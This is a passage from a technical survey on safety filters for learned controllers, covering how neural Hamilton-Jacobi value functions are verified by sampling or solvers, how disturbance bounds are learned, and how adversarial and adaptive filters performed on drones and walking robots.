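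The safety proof requires an exact deterministic model in which the control enters linearly, a verified base set, and constraints enforced along the whole backup run, but the implementation checks only a finite number of points on that run. Safety between sampling times also requires sufficiently smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate. The model includes no disturbance, and no theorem shows that training finds the best policy.

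The backup network needs no verification. If it performs poorly, the simulated runs fail from more states and the backup set shrinks, but the guarantee still holds inside that set.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks whose reference paths were designed to leave the safe set. In the first, a ground vehicle is given a path that weaves 2.5 metres to each side of the centre, but it must stay within 1.8 metres. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables is given a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but it must stay below a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed.

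| Method | Lateral error, vehicle (m) | Safe episodes | Position error, quadrotor (m) | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Switching to a backup (MPS) | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| Control barrier filter (CBF-RL) | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
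| Average limit (SAC-Lag) | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Average limit (CPO) | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |

On the vehicle task, SAC-Lag tracked the line as closely as the learned backup did, but it left the safe set in 70% of episodes. In a separate test with a longer time limit, the learned backup set covered 98% of the examined slice of the maximal safe set computed by a grid solver.

Most of the computation goes into training. The quadrotor's task policy took about 13 hours to train on one GPU, while each decision afterwards took 0.62 milliseconds. Removing the layer from the trained quadrotor policy left no episode safe. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45% worse.

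## Checking and correcting learned value functions

A learned value function can label an unsafe state as safe, as when the network outputs 1 for the car at 20 metres and 12 m/s, where the true value is -4. It can also label a safe state as unsafe. If the network outputs -1 for the car at 26 metres and the same speed, where the true value is 2, the filter brakes two metres earlier than it has to.

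Overestimating the value breaks the safety guarantee, while underestimating it only reduces performance, as long as the filter's emergency action is sound. The filter takes that action from the network's gradient, which can point the wrong way even if the network underestimates every value. Most checks therefore test the value function together with the controller derived from it.

### Raising the threshold by sampling

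The simplest correction is to find states that the network wrongly labels as safe and raise the filter's threshold until it excludes them. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw random states whose learned value is above the current threshold.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each state and record the smallest margin.
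3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed states, and return to step 1 with new states.
4. Stop when a whole batch succeeds.

For example, if runs fail from states with learned values of 0.3, 1 and 2.2, the threshold rises to 2.2. In a model without disturbance, a successful run proves that its starting state is safe, because the control it used works. A failed run doesn't prove that its starting state is unsafe, since another control might work, but excluding that state is still right because the filter would use the same controller that failed.

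One test of the method used a car that drives at constant speed and steers around a disc with a radius of 0.25. The network was deliberately trained for only 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. The correction took four batches and raised the threshold to 0.37, which is more than the disc's radius. Afterwards, only about three in a million sampled states failed. With a fully trained network, the threshold ended slightly below zero, so the correction enlarged the safe set.

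A single threshold must be strict enough for the region with the worst errors, and it applies equally strictly everywhere else. In the undertrained network, the errors were concentrated around one heading, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict how badly each state would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by that prediction, and corrected each group separately. The safe set grew by 35%. For a problem with nine state variables, in which three cars avoid one another, they used a single threshold, and the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

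### What 13,809 safe runs support

Suppose an engineer fixes a set of states in advance, draws 13,809 of them independently, and the controller succeeds from every one. If the controller actually failed from a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set, the chance of that result would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{13809}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about one in a million:

$$N = \frac{\ln 10^{-6}}{\ln 0.999} \approx 13{,}808.6.$$

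The engineer can therefore say with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$ that the controller fails from less than 0.1% of the states in the set. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the test needs no more runs for a drone than for the car.

The test also works if some runs fail. For $k$ failures in $N$ runs, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, choose $\varepsilon$ so that

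$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a misleading result, here $10^{-6}$. With 13,809 runs, one failure raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.12%, and ten failures raise it to about 0.25%.

The set must be fixed before the test. If the engineer raises the threshold after some failures and then counts the same runs again, the remaining runs all succeed by construction, which proves nothing. New states solve this, although each new batch is another chance to pass by luck. Over ten batches, the chance of a misleading pass is at most ten in a million instead of one. The 2022 paper uses a larger sample,

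$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right),$$

which is 29,632 runs in this example and more than covers the repeated attempts.

Tolerating a few failures can make the certified safe set much larger. In the three-car problem, Lin and Bansal could certify 56% of the state space when they required a batch without failures, with at most 0.001% of it unsafe. When they allowed failures, they could certify 81%, with at most 0.026% unsafe.

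They also derived the same bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's errors on held-out examples to bound its error on the next one. They proved that split conformal prediction, the common version of the method, reduces to scenario optimisation, the sampling theory behind the first derivation. Either method therefore works equally well for this test.

If the learned safe set is poor, there may be no threshold that meets the required safety limit. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, no part of the learned set met a limit of 0.01% unsafe states. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the smallest margins from simulated runs, with a thousand times more weight on overestimates than on underestimates. The new network's certified set covered 19% of the state space. For the three cars, where the first network was already good, the same retraining enlarged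 the certified set by only 2.3%.

### What the runs leave out

The 0.1% bound applies to the average failure rate over starting states drawn from the whole set, but a filter uses its emergency controller mainly near the boundary. If the states near the boundary make up 1% of the set and account for all the failures, the controller could fail from up to 10% of those states.

Both papers simulate systems without disturbance and leave worst-case disturbances to later work. The car at 20 metres and 12 m/s would pass every such test, although its true value is -4. Adding random gusts would not help much, because they largely cancel out while the car brakes.

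Simulated runs can't reveal an error in the model, such as a brake delay that the simulator omits. A successful run shows safety only for the length of the simulation.

### Calibrating an ensemble

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction first to set a safety filter's threshold and then to test the finished filter.

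The first stage simulates the learned safe controller from 10,000 held-out states and records how much the network overestimates each result. It then sets a correction large enough to cover, for example, 94% of these errors. The filter subtracts this correction from the learned value of the state that the nominal action would lead to, and overrides the action if the difference is zero or negative.

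This stage does not by itself guarantee a safe run. The 94% applies to one state at a time, and a run has up to 200 steps. The corrected filter also intervenes earlier, so it visits different states from those used for calibration, and the authors acknowledge that this may invalidate the guarantee. They also score the simulated runs with the 2019 discounted safety equation, which can give a positive score to a run that ends in failure, so even a perfectly calibrated network could still accept a state that leads to failure.

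The second stage avoids these problems by running the complete filter from new starting states and counting actual failures. This gives a bound like the one for the 13,809 runs, which holds for starting states drawn in the same way.

One experiment used five independently trained networks on a highway problem with ten state variables, in which a car must overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. Without a filter, the nominal controller failed in 46% of 50 runs. Filters using one network each reduced this to between 2% and 22%, and the ensemble of all five reduced it to 4%, or two of 50 runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, so 50 runs are too few to tell whether the ensemble is better or worse than its best member.

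The ensemble allows the nominal action if any of the five corrected values is positive, so one overconfident network can let through an action that the other four would block. Requiring all five values to be positive would be more cautious, but more caution may also lead to failures. The network with the largest correction had the highest failure rate, 22%. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its safe controller took over so early that it had to act in states that were rare in its training data.

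### Proving safety for every state

Random tests can always miss a small group of failures. To rule out failures altogether, a solver has to check every state in a region. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, check two conditions for a learned value function $V_\theta$ and a fixed controller:

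- Wherever $V_\theta(x) \ge 0$, the margin $\ell(x)$ is also at least zero.
- Wherever $V_\theta(x) \ge 0$, the controller leads to a next state where $V_\theta$ is again at least zero.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in the set stays there forever and never fails. $V_\theta$ only has to define a set that the controller can keep the system in, so it can differ from the true value function.

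On a calm road, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and updates ten times a second. The function $p - v$ fails the second condition. At 12 metres and 12 m/s, its value falls from zero to about -0.8 after one step of braking. The function $p - 3v$ passes for speeds up to 12 m/s. It is a valid proof of safety, though a very cautious one, since it requires 36 metres at 12 m/s when 18 would be enough.

For a neural network, the solver searches for a counterexample, such as a state with $V_\theta \ge 0$ whose successor has a negative value. Yang and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. A ReLU unit outputs $z = \max(a,0)$, where $a$ is its input. If $a$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the program represents the unit by

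$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le a - l(1-b), \qquad z \le ub, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $z=a$ when $b=1$ and $z=0$ when $b=0$. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all the constraints, there is no counterexample, so the condition holds for every state in the region.

Forty units that can each be on or off have about $10^{12}$ combinations. The solver can rule out most of them without trying them, but the computation time still grows quickly. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a relatively small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours.

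Yang and colleagues train the network to make verification easier. They first use a fast gradient search to find counterexamples in batches, and train the network on them until the search finds almost none. Only then do they run the slower solver to find the rest. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, in some cases to nothing. To counter this, a term in the loss encourages the set to include safe states from which the controller enters it in one step. Another term reduces the number of linear pieces in the network. They obtained verified networks for all nine tasks in their benchmark.

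The proofs assume that the dynamics, the controller and the margin are piecewise linear and that there is no disturbance. If a neural network is used in place of the machine's dynamics, the proof applies only to that network.

### Certifying only the neighbourhood

A filter only needs a proof for the states that the machine might be in now, rather than every state at once. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) certify a small ball of states around the current one against every disturbance within a bound.

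They first learn a reach-avoid value with the equation

$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max\{g(x),\ \gamma V(x_{\text{next}})\}\right\}.$$

As in the sign-preserving equation for avoidance, the discount doesn't change the sign of the exact value. The value is also Lipschitz continuous if $\gamma$ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1, which may make it easier to learn. The certificate uses only the learned controller, so it remains valid even if the learned value is wrong.

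The method simulates the controller once without disturbance and records its actions. If the true starting state is within $\varepsilon_x$ of the simulated one, and no disturbance is larger than $\varepsilon_d$, then after $t$ steps of the same actions the two runs differ by at most

$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x + \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} L_x^\tau L_d\,\varepsilon_d.$$

The constants $L_x$ and $L_d$ limit how much one step can magnify a difference in the state or the disturbance. If the simulated run reaches the target and has enough clearance at each step along the way to absorb $\Delta_t$, every state in the ball can reach the target safely.

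The allowance grows exponentially with the number of steps whenever $L_x$ exceeds 1. For the car at ten steps a second, $L_x$ is about 1.05. After three seconds, the disturbance contributes 6.8 to the allowance, although a steady push could move the car by only 4.5 metres. After ten seconds, it contributes about 290, compared with a true displacement of 50 metres. A second, less cautious certificate encloses the possible states in a tighter convex set and uses second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation, to find the worst one.

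In a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, the learned controller succeeded from 89% of random states in its learned set and from all the sampled states in the certified set. Li and colleagues then flew real drones from 50 certified states. One drone overtook the other from every starting state, not counting a few crashes caused by low batteries or failures of the motion-capture system. Excluding these crashes is reasonable for testing the theorem, but a drone in service will also have such failures.

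Each certificate took at most about a tenth of a second to compute, and the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. However, certifying a whole region in advance, with ten balls along each of 12 axes, would require $10^{12}$ certificates. As in any reach-avoid problem, the guarantee also ends when the drone reaches the target.

### From a residual to a bound on the value

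A proof can also start from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Suppose that at every state and time

$$V_\theta \le \ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla V_\theta) \ge -\delta,$$

and that $V_\theta = \ell$ at the final time $T$. Then $V_\theta$ exceeds the true value by at most $\delta(T-t)$. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, prove this by subtracting $\delta(T-t)$ from $V_\theta$. The subtraction leaves the gradient unchanged and raises the time derivative by $\delta$, so the second expression is now at least zero. The result is a subsolution, a function for which both terms of the avoidance equation are zero or positive. By the comparison principle, it lies at or below the true value.

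With $\delta = 0.1$ and a horizon of four seconds, a threshold of 0.4 therefore removes every unsafe state. A subsolution also provides a safety guarantee for its own controller. The first inequality means that the margin is never below the learned value, and the second means that the control chosen from the network's gradient keeps that value from falling, whatever the disturbance does.

Reinforcement learning problems may have no final time, so the discount has to limit the error instead. Adding a constant $c$ to a discounted value leaves its gradient unchanged and shifts the equation by $\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the discount rate. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, use this identity to turn a bound on the error in the equation into a bound on the error in the value. If the error in the equation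 is at most 0.1 everywhere and the discount rate is 0.1 per second, the error in the value is at most 1. They can also derive a bound on the value error from a bound on the error in the Bellman update.

If the learned value is off by at most 1, the true boundary lies between its level sets at -1 and 1. This gives one set that contains the backward reachable tube and another that lies inside it. Solanki and colleagues established the bound with a satisfiability modulo theories solver, which can prove that no state in a region violates a given formula. Their example was a double integrator, a system whose only states are position and velocity.

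### Training for conservative errors

Ordinary neural solvers penalise residuals of either sign equally, so they are about as likely to overestimate the value as to underestimate it. ConDR trains the network towards a subsolution instead. Like Park and Tu's method, it keeps the value from exceeding the margin, here by writing it as

$$V_\theta(x,t) = \ell(x) - (T-t)\,\operatorname{softplus}(N_\theta(x,t)),$$

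where softplus is a smooth function that is always positive.

The main term of the loss is positive only where $\partial V_\theta/\partial t + H$ falls below a small margin $\varepsilon$. Used alone, this term made the network label every state as unsafe, which satisfies the inequality but is useless. A second term therefore requires the learned value function to be no more conservative than necessary, either by matching the margin function or by keeping $\partial V_\theta/\partial t + H$ close to $\varepsilon$. A third term mildly penalizes excess conservatism.

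Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true value and at most $\varepsilon(T-t)$ below it. A function that meets the stricter inequality also remains safe if the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by up to $\varepsilon$. For the car at 12 m/s, the value changes by 4 for each m/s of speed, so an allowance of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ covers only 0.05 m/s² of extra acceleration.

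These theorems don't prove that the trained network satisfies the inequality everywhere. On the two-vehicle pursuit game with six state variables, ConDR labelled 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach, but it labelled 0.65% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. The table shows how often vehicles crashed when each network was used as a filter, starting from states that nobody had checked for safety.

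| Problem | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit game | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Pursuit game, separate positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor near a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable. But in the six-variable game, ConDR also crashed against a learned opponent in 7.8% of runs that began in states verified as safe. A network that mislabels so few states can still make a poor filter, because the runs repeatedly pass close to the boundary and depend on the gradient there.

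Raising the threshold of an ordinary network has part of the same effect. When Givens and colleagues adjusted both networks to mislabel at most 1% of the unsafe states in the six-variable game, their unsafe sets had almost the same volume. In the three-variable game, ConDR avoided every collision from verified starts against a simple pursuer. The other networks needed a higher threshold to match this and intervened 60 to 80% more often.

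For larger systems, the ConDR paper estimated $\delta$ from 200,000 random states and times. With 99.9% confidence, the estimated bound holds at 99% of such points, but the theorem requires a bound that holds at every point. A false solution like the one on the canal could easily fit within the remaining 1%. ConDR therefore makes unsafe mistakes rarer but does not formally certify the trained network.

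The methods differ in what they guarantee and in how far researchers have scaled them:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold, Lin and Bansal | Limited share of unsafe states, with high confidence | Independent starts, accurate simulator, no disturbance | 9 variables |
| Calibrated ensemble, Tabbara and colleagues | Limited chance of failure per run, with chosen confidence | Test starts drawn as in use | 10 variables |
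| Mixed-integer proof, Yang and colleagues | Every state in the verified set stays safe forever | Piecewise-linear model, controller and margin; no disturbance | Nine benchmark tasks; over two hours for a small network with 4 variables |
| Local certificate, Li and colleagues | Every state in a ball reaches the target safely | Known dynamics and disturbance bound | 12 variables |
| Certified reinforcement learning, Solanki and colleagues | Sets that enclose the true tube from inside and outside | Error bound proved over the whole region | 2 variables |
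| ConDR, Givens and colleagues | Exact solution never overestimates safety; sampled evidence for the trained network | Inequality holds everywhere; model error within $\varepsilon$ | 13 variables |

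## Safety when the model is uncertain

A model never matches the machine exactly, so reachability analysis treats the mismatch as part of the disturbance. Suppose a car's true acceleration is $u + d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is an unknown function of the state. The engineer only needs a bound $D$ on the size of $d(x)$.

A wider bound covers more errors but shrinks the safe set. The car's stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2(4-D))$, which gives these results:

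| Bound $D$ (m/s²) | Guaranteed deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed 20 m from the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 6.3 |

With a bound of 4 m/s², the disturbance can cancel the brakes completely, so a car moving towards the wall is unsafe at any distance. A bound that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the filter brakes too late, as with the car on the steep hill.

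### Learning the bound from data

In 2014 Anayo Akametalu and colleagues proposed estimating the disturbance from the machine's own motion. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* builds on that work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the state, the action and the measured acceleration while the machine runs.
2. Subtract the acceleration that the model predicts. The difference is a noisy measurement of $d$ at that state.
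3. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements, which gives an estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every state.
4. Use the interval $\bar d(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$ as the disturbance bound at that state, and solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation again.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that the function's values at any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values at two states vary together, and it usually decreases with the distance between them. After one measurement $\hat d$ at state $x_1$, with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ and a prior mean of zero, the estimate at any state $x$ is

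$$\bar d(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_n^2}\,\hat d, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose that before the car has driven at all, its disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² everywhere, so the 95% interval is about -1 to 1. The car then measures a push of 0.4 m/s² towards the wall, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At the measured state, the interval narrows to between 0.19 and 0.58. At a state whose disturbance has a correlation of 0.5 with the disturbance at the measured state, the interval is -0.66 to 1.05, and far away it stays at about -1 to 1. If enough data lowered the upper limit to 0.58 everywhere, the stopping distance from 10 m/s would fall from 16.7 to 14.6 metres.

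The bound is now an estimate, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The interval contains the true disturbance with 95% probability at each state separately. The car passes through many states, so 95% is not the probability that it stays safe. If the errors at twenty states were independent, all twenty intervals would contain the true disturbance only 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the actual probability is higher.

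The interval's 95% coverage also depends on the kernel. The quadrotor experiments below used a common kernel that assumes the disturbance is smooth, with parameters fitted to the data. A patch of ice with a sharp edge violates that assumption, so the interval there could miss the true disturbance far more than 5% of the time.

Planners can also use Gaussian processes to predict motion. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) argue that existing planners of this kind either use approximations that void the safety guarantee or are too conservative. Their planner simulates sampled versions of the dynamics and guarantees safety with high probability. They demonstrate it on two numerical examples.

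### Checking the bound during operation

Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and the old bound may turn out to be wrong in the meantime. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues therefore check the bound against new measurements while the machine runs.

They first prove that it is enough for the bound to be right at every state on one level set, such as all states with a value of 3. The safe control then keeps the value from falling below 3, even if the bound is wrong at lower values. Suppose the last three metres of road before the wall are icy. With the original bound of 1 m/s², the states with value 3 satisfy $p = 3 + v^2/6$, so none of them is on the ice. A car that starts braking when its value falls to 3 stops before the ice, while one that waits until the value is zero may reach the ice at 4.2 m/s.

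This result doesn't identify which level set the filter should use. One solution is to compute the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one level set between zero and the current value. The filter overrides the learner when this probability drops below a chosen threshold. In principle, this gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once, so Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues also developed a check that requires less computation.

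The check that needs less computation considers only the current state. Suppose the disturbance bound is -1 to 1 m/s², and the original estimate had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.51. If new measurements raise the mean to 0.8 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound falls from 95% to 65%. With a threshold of 70%, the filter would now apply the safe control even if the value is well above zero. This check guarantees only that the value is unlikely to fall at the current state, not at the states the machine will visit next.

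### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotors learning to follow a changing target height. The safety model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and failure meant touching the floor or a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

In one flight, the learner started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² and applied full thrust in time. For the next half minute or so, it intervened repeatedly near the floor. The drone never crashed during the flight, but these overrides slowed the learning, because the algorithm was on-policy and gained little from the filter's actions. After about 40 seconds the drone could climb towards its target, and after 60 it followed the target roughly, with overrides only during fast descents.

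Another flight started with the same bound but updated it from data. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer fitted a Gaussian process and took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set. The set was too large, because 10 seconds of data had produced too narrow a bound. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound, and the online check kept it away from the floor. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the drone resumed its task. The drone stayed inside this final safe set throughout the flight, even before the computer had calculated it.

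The last experiment introduced a disturbance that the model didn't cover. A smaller drone flew with an assumed bound of 2 m/s², and after about 45 seconds the researchers switched on a fan on the floor. Without the online check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the drone out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

The fan test is the clearest evidence for online checking, although it compares only two flights. The test also suited the method, because the fan's effect grew as the drone descended, so the drone could measure it before it became dangerous. A car that drives onto ice is already sliding when it takes its first unusual measurement.

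*LEAP-CBF* (2026) reports a hardware test in which an obstacle's motion departed from the model used to train the safety filters. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked between waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. The filters were trained on the assumption that the drone would keep a constant heading and speed, but in the test it randomly turned towards the robot. One such turn caused a collision under a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, while the paper's own filter avoided it.

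Adaptive shielding also adjusts the filter to errors in the model. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) starts from an approximate model, estimates how much the local mismatch affects safety, and makes the filter more conservative to account for it. The method works with any off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. Lu and colleagues used it to train a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, in the real world with what they call "minimal human intervention".

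### Training an opponent

Gaussian processes and grid solvers both become impractical with many state variables. A walking robot has 30 to 50, and the worst push depends on its current posture. Researchers train a second network to choose the disturbance for such robots.

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains a controller and a disturbance against each other in simulation. A critic learns the safety value of each combination of state, control and disturbance. The controller learns to choose actions that raise this value, and the disturbance learns to lower it. Each can overfit to its latest opponent and lose to an older one, so the method keeps a leaderboard of the best controllers and disturbances, ranked by playing them against each other.

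Before passing a task action, the ISAACS filter simulates that action followed by the learned safety controller. It then computes a set around the simulated path that contains every state the disturbance could lead to, and passes the action only if the whole set avoids failure. The check covers every disturbance within the bound, even if the learned networks are poor. But the computed set is larger than necessary, and the filter intervened about five times as often as a least-restrictive one.

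Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, replace that set with a single simulated run. Whenever the task controller proposes an action, their filter does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one step.
2. Continue with the learned safety controller, and let the learned disturbance attack throughout.
3. Pass the action if the robot reaches a stable stance within the time limit without failing first. Otherwise, apply the safety controller.

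A simple controller can hold the stable stance indefinitely, so a short simulation that reaches it is enough to show that the system can stay safe afterwards. In simulated tests, shortening the time limit made the filter intervene more often but caused no falls. When the limit was short, a version that only checked for falls within it did worse than no filter.

### What a simulated win shows

A safety guarantee has to cover every allowed disturbance, but the simulation tests only the one the opponent has learned. Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the opponent has learned to push at only 0.5 m/s². The car stops in 14.3 metres in the simulation, so the filter accepts the state. With an allowed push of 1 m/s², the car would need 16.7 metres to stop and would hit the wall.

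If the safety controller fails in even one simulated run against an allowed disturbance, it can't guarantee safety from that run's starting state, at least in the simulator. Training a stronger opponent to choose the disturbances makes the test harder to pass, but passing still doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

*MAGICS* (2024) improves the training with an algorithm that provably converges to a local solution of the game. At such a solution, neither side can gain by changing its network slightly, though a very different attack might still succeed. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this algorithm to build filters for competing robots, in a game with 62 observations and 12 control inputs per robot.

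The simulated run is still useful because it tests the proposed action from the robot's actual state. A filter that relies only on the critic accepts an unsafe action whenever the critic overestimates its value, whereas the gameplay filter also requires the safety controller to survive the simulated attack. The gameplay filter's remaining errors come from weak opponents and differences between the simulator and the real robot.

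### Tests on walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter on two four-legged robots, using a model with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. In training, the disturbance could push the torso with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. In the tests, people pulled the robots with a rope or made them walk over uneven ground, which training had not included.

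The table gives the results for the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40. The critic filter uses the learned value alone.

| Controller | Runs without a fall, pulling | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the robot failed only in runs where the peak force reached at least 52.7 newtons, slightly above the limit used in training. With the critic filter, it fell at 40 newtons. On uneven ground, a difference as large as 10 against 5 would arise by chance in only about 3% of comparisons between equally good filters. However, the robot took 41 seconds to reach the goal there with the gameplay filter, compared with 16 seconds without a filter.

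The other robot, a Unitree Go2, stayed upright in 8 of 10 pulling runs with the gameplay filter and 7 with the manufacturer's walking controller, so the test doesn't show which is better. The robot withstood a stronger pull with the filter, 215 newtons against 135, and didn't fall with either method in the five runs with pulls of up to 50 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they couldn't reproduce identical pulls, so small differences between methods mean little.

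In pulling tests on the S40, a controller trained against a learned opponent withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction of the pull. A controller trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 newtons. Random disturbances rarely include the worst one, and the chance of finding it falls exponentially with the number of disturbance inputs. A robot holding a fixed stance did at least as well as the controller trained against the opponent, withstanding 140 to 174 newtons, but it can't hold that stance while walking.

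*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a harder task, in which a Go2 jumps across a 25-centimetre gap while a learned opponent pushes it with up to 30 newtons. It compares three filters, each over 1,000 simulated episodes. The robot rarely crossed with a filter that only avoided failure. With a reach-avoid filter, it often crossed but could fall on landing, because the task ended when it reached the far side. The new filter also requires the robot to stay safe after landing, and succeeded significantly more often than the other two.

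### A threshold that moves

A filter can also respond directly to errors in the learned value, without estimating the disturbance that causes them. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the filter's threshold while the machine runs. Ordinary conformal prediction sets a fixed correction before deployment and assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. The order does matter for successive states of a moving machine, so they use a version for time series that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021.

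After each step, the filter compares the value it predicted for the chosen action, $Q(x_t,u_t)$, with $R_t$, the right-hand side of the 2019 discounted safety equation computed from the state that the machine actually reached. The score $\max\{Q(x_t,u_t) - R_t,\ 0\}$ measures how far the prediction was too high. The filter keeps all past scores and picks a correction $q_t$ that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of them don't exceed. It passes the next task action only if the predicted value is above

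$$q_t + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t).$$

If the prediction is too high by at most $q_t$, the learned value at the next state is then at least $\varepsilon$.

The filter also adjusts $\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the score exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. With a target error rate of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. One error in five steps therefore leaves it unchanged.

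Suppose the past scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5, and $\alpha_t$ is 0.2. The correction is 0.6. If the next score is 0.9, that counts as an error, $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.16, and the correction rises to 1.5. After several more errors, the correction becomes infinite and the safe controller takes over. The correction can also fall to zero if there are no errors for a long time.

The theorem bounds the average error rate over $T$ steps. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the average differs from the target by at most $17/T$. This allows at most 217 errors over 1,000 steps and 37 over 100 steps.

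The theorem doesn't guarantee safety at every step, because it doesn't limit when the errors occur. They could all come while the car is approaching the wall. The filter also learns from an error only after it has happened, which is too late if that error causes a crash. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the result a soft guarantee.

The guarantee is weaker still for the steps on which the task controller acts. Huriot and colleagues state that at least 80% of those steps will meet the safety constraint in the long run, but their theorem only limits errors to 20% of all steps. If the task controller acts on half the steps and all the errors fall on those, up to 40% of its steps can be errors.

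An error here means only that the network's estimate differed from its own later estimate. At the experiments' $\gamma = 0.98$ and ten steps per second, even an exact solution of the discounted equation would accept the car travelling at 12 m/s from about 19 metres instead of 24. The filter would record no errors because the predictions would be consistent. The theorem also doesn't show that the safe controller works.

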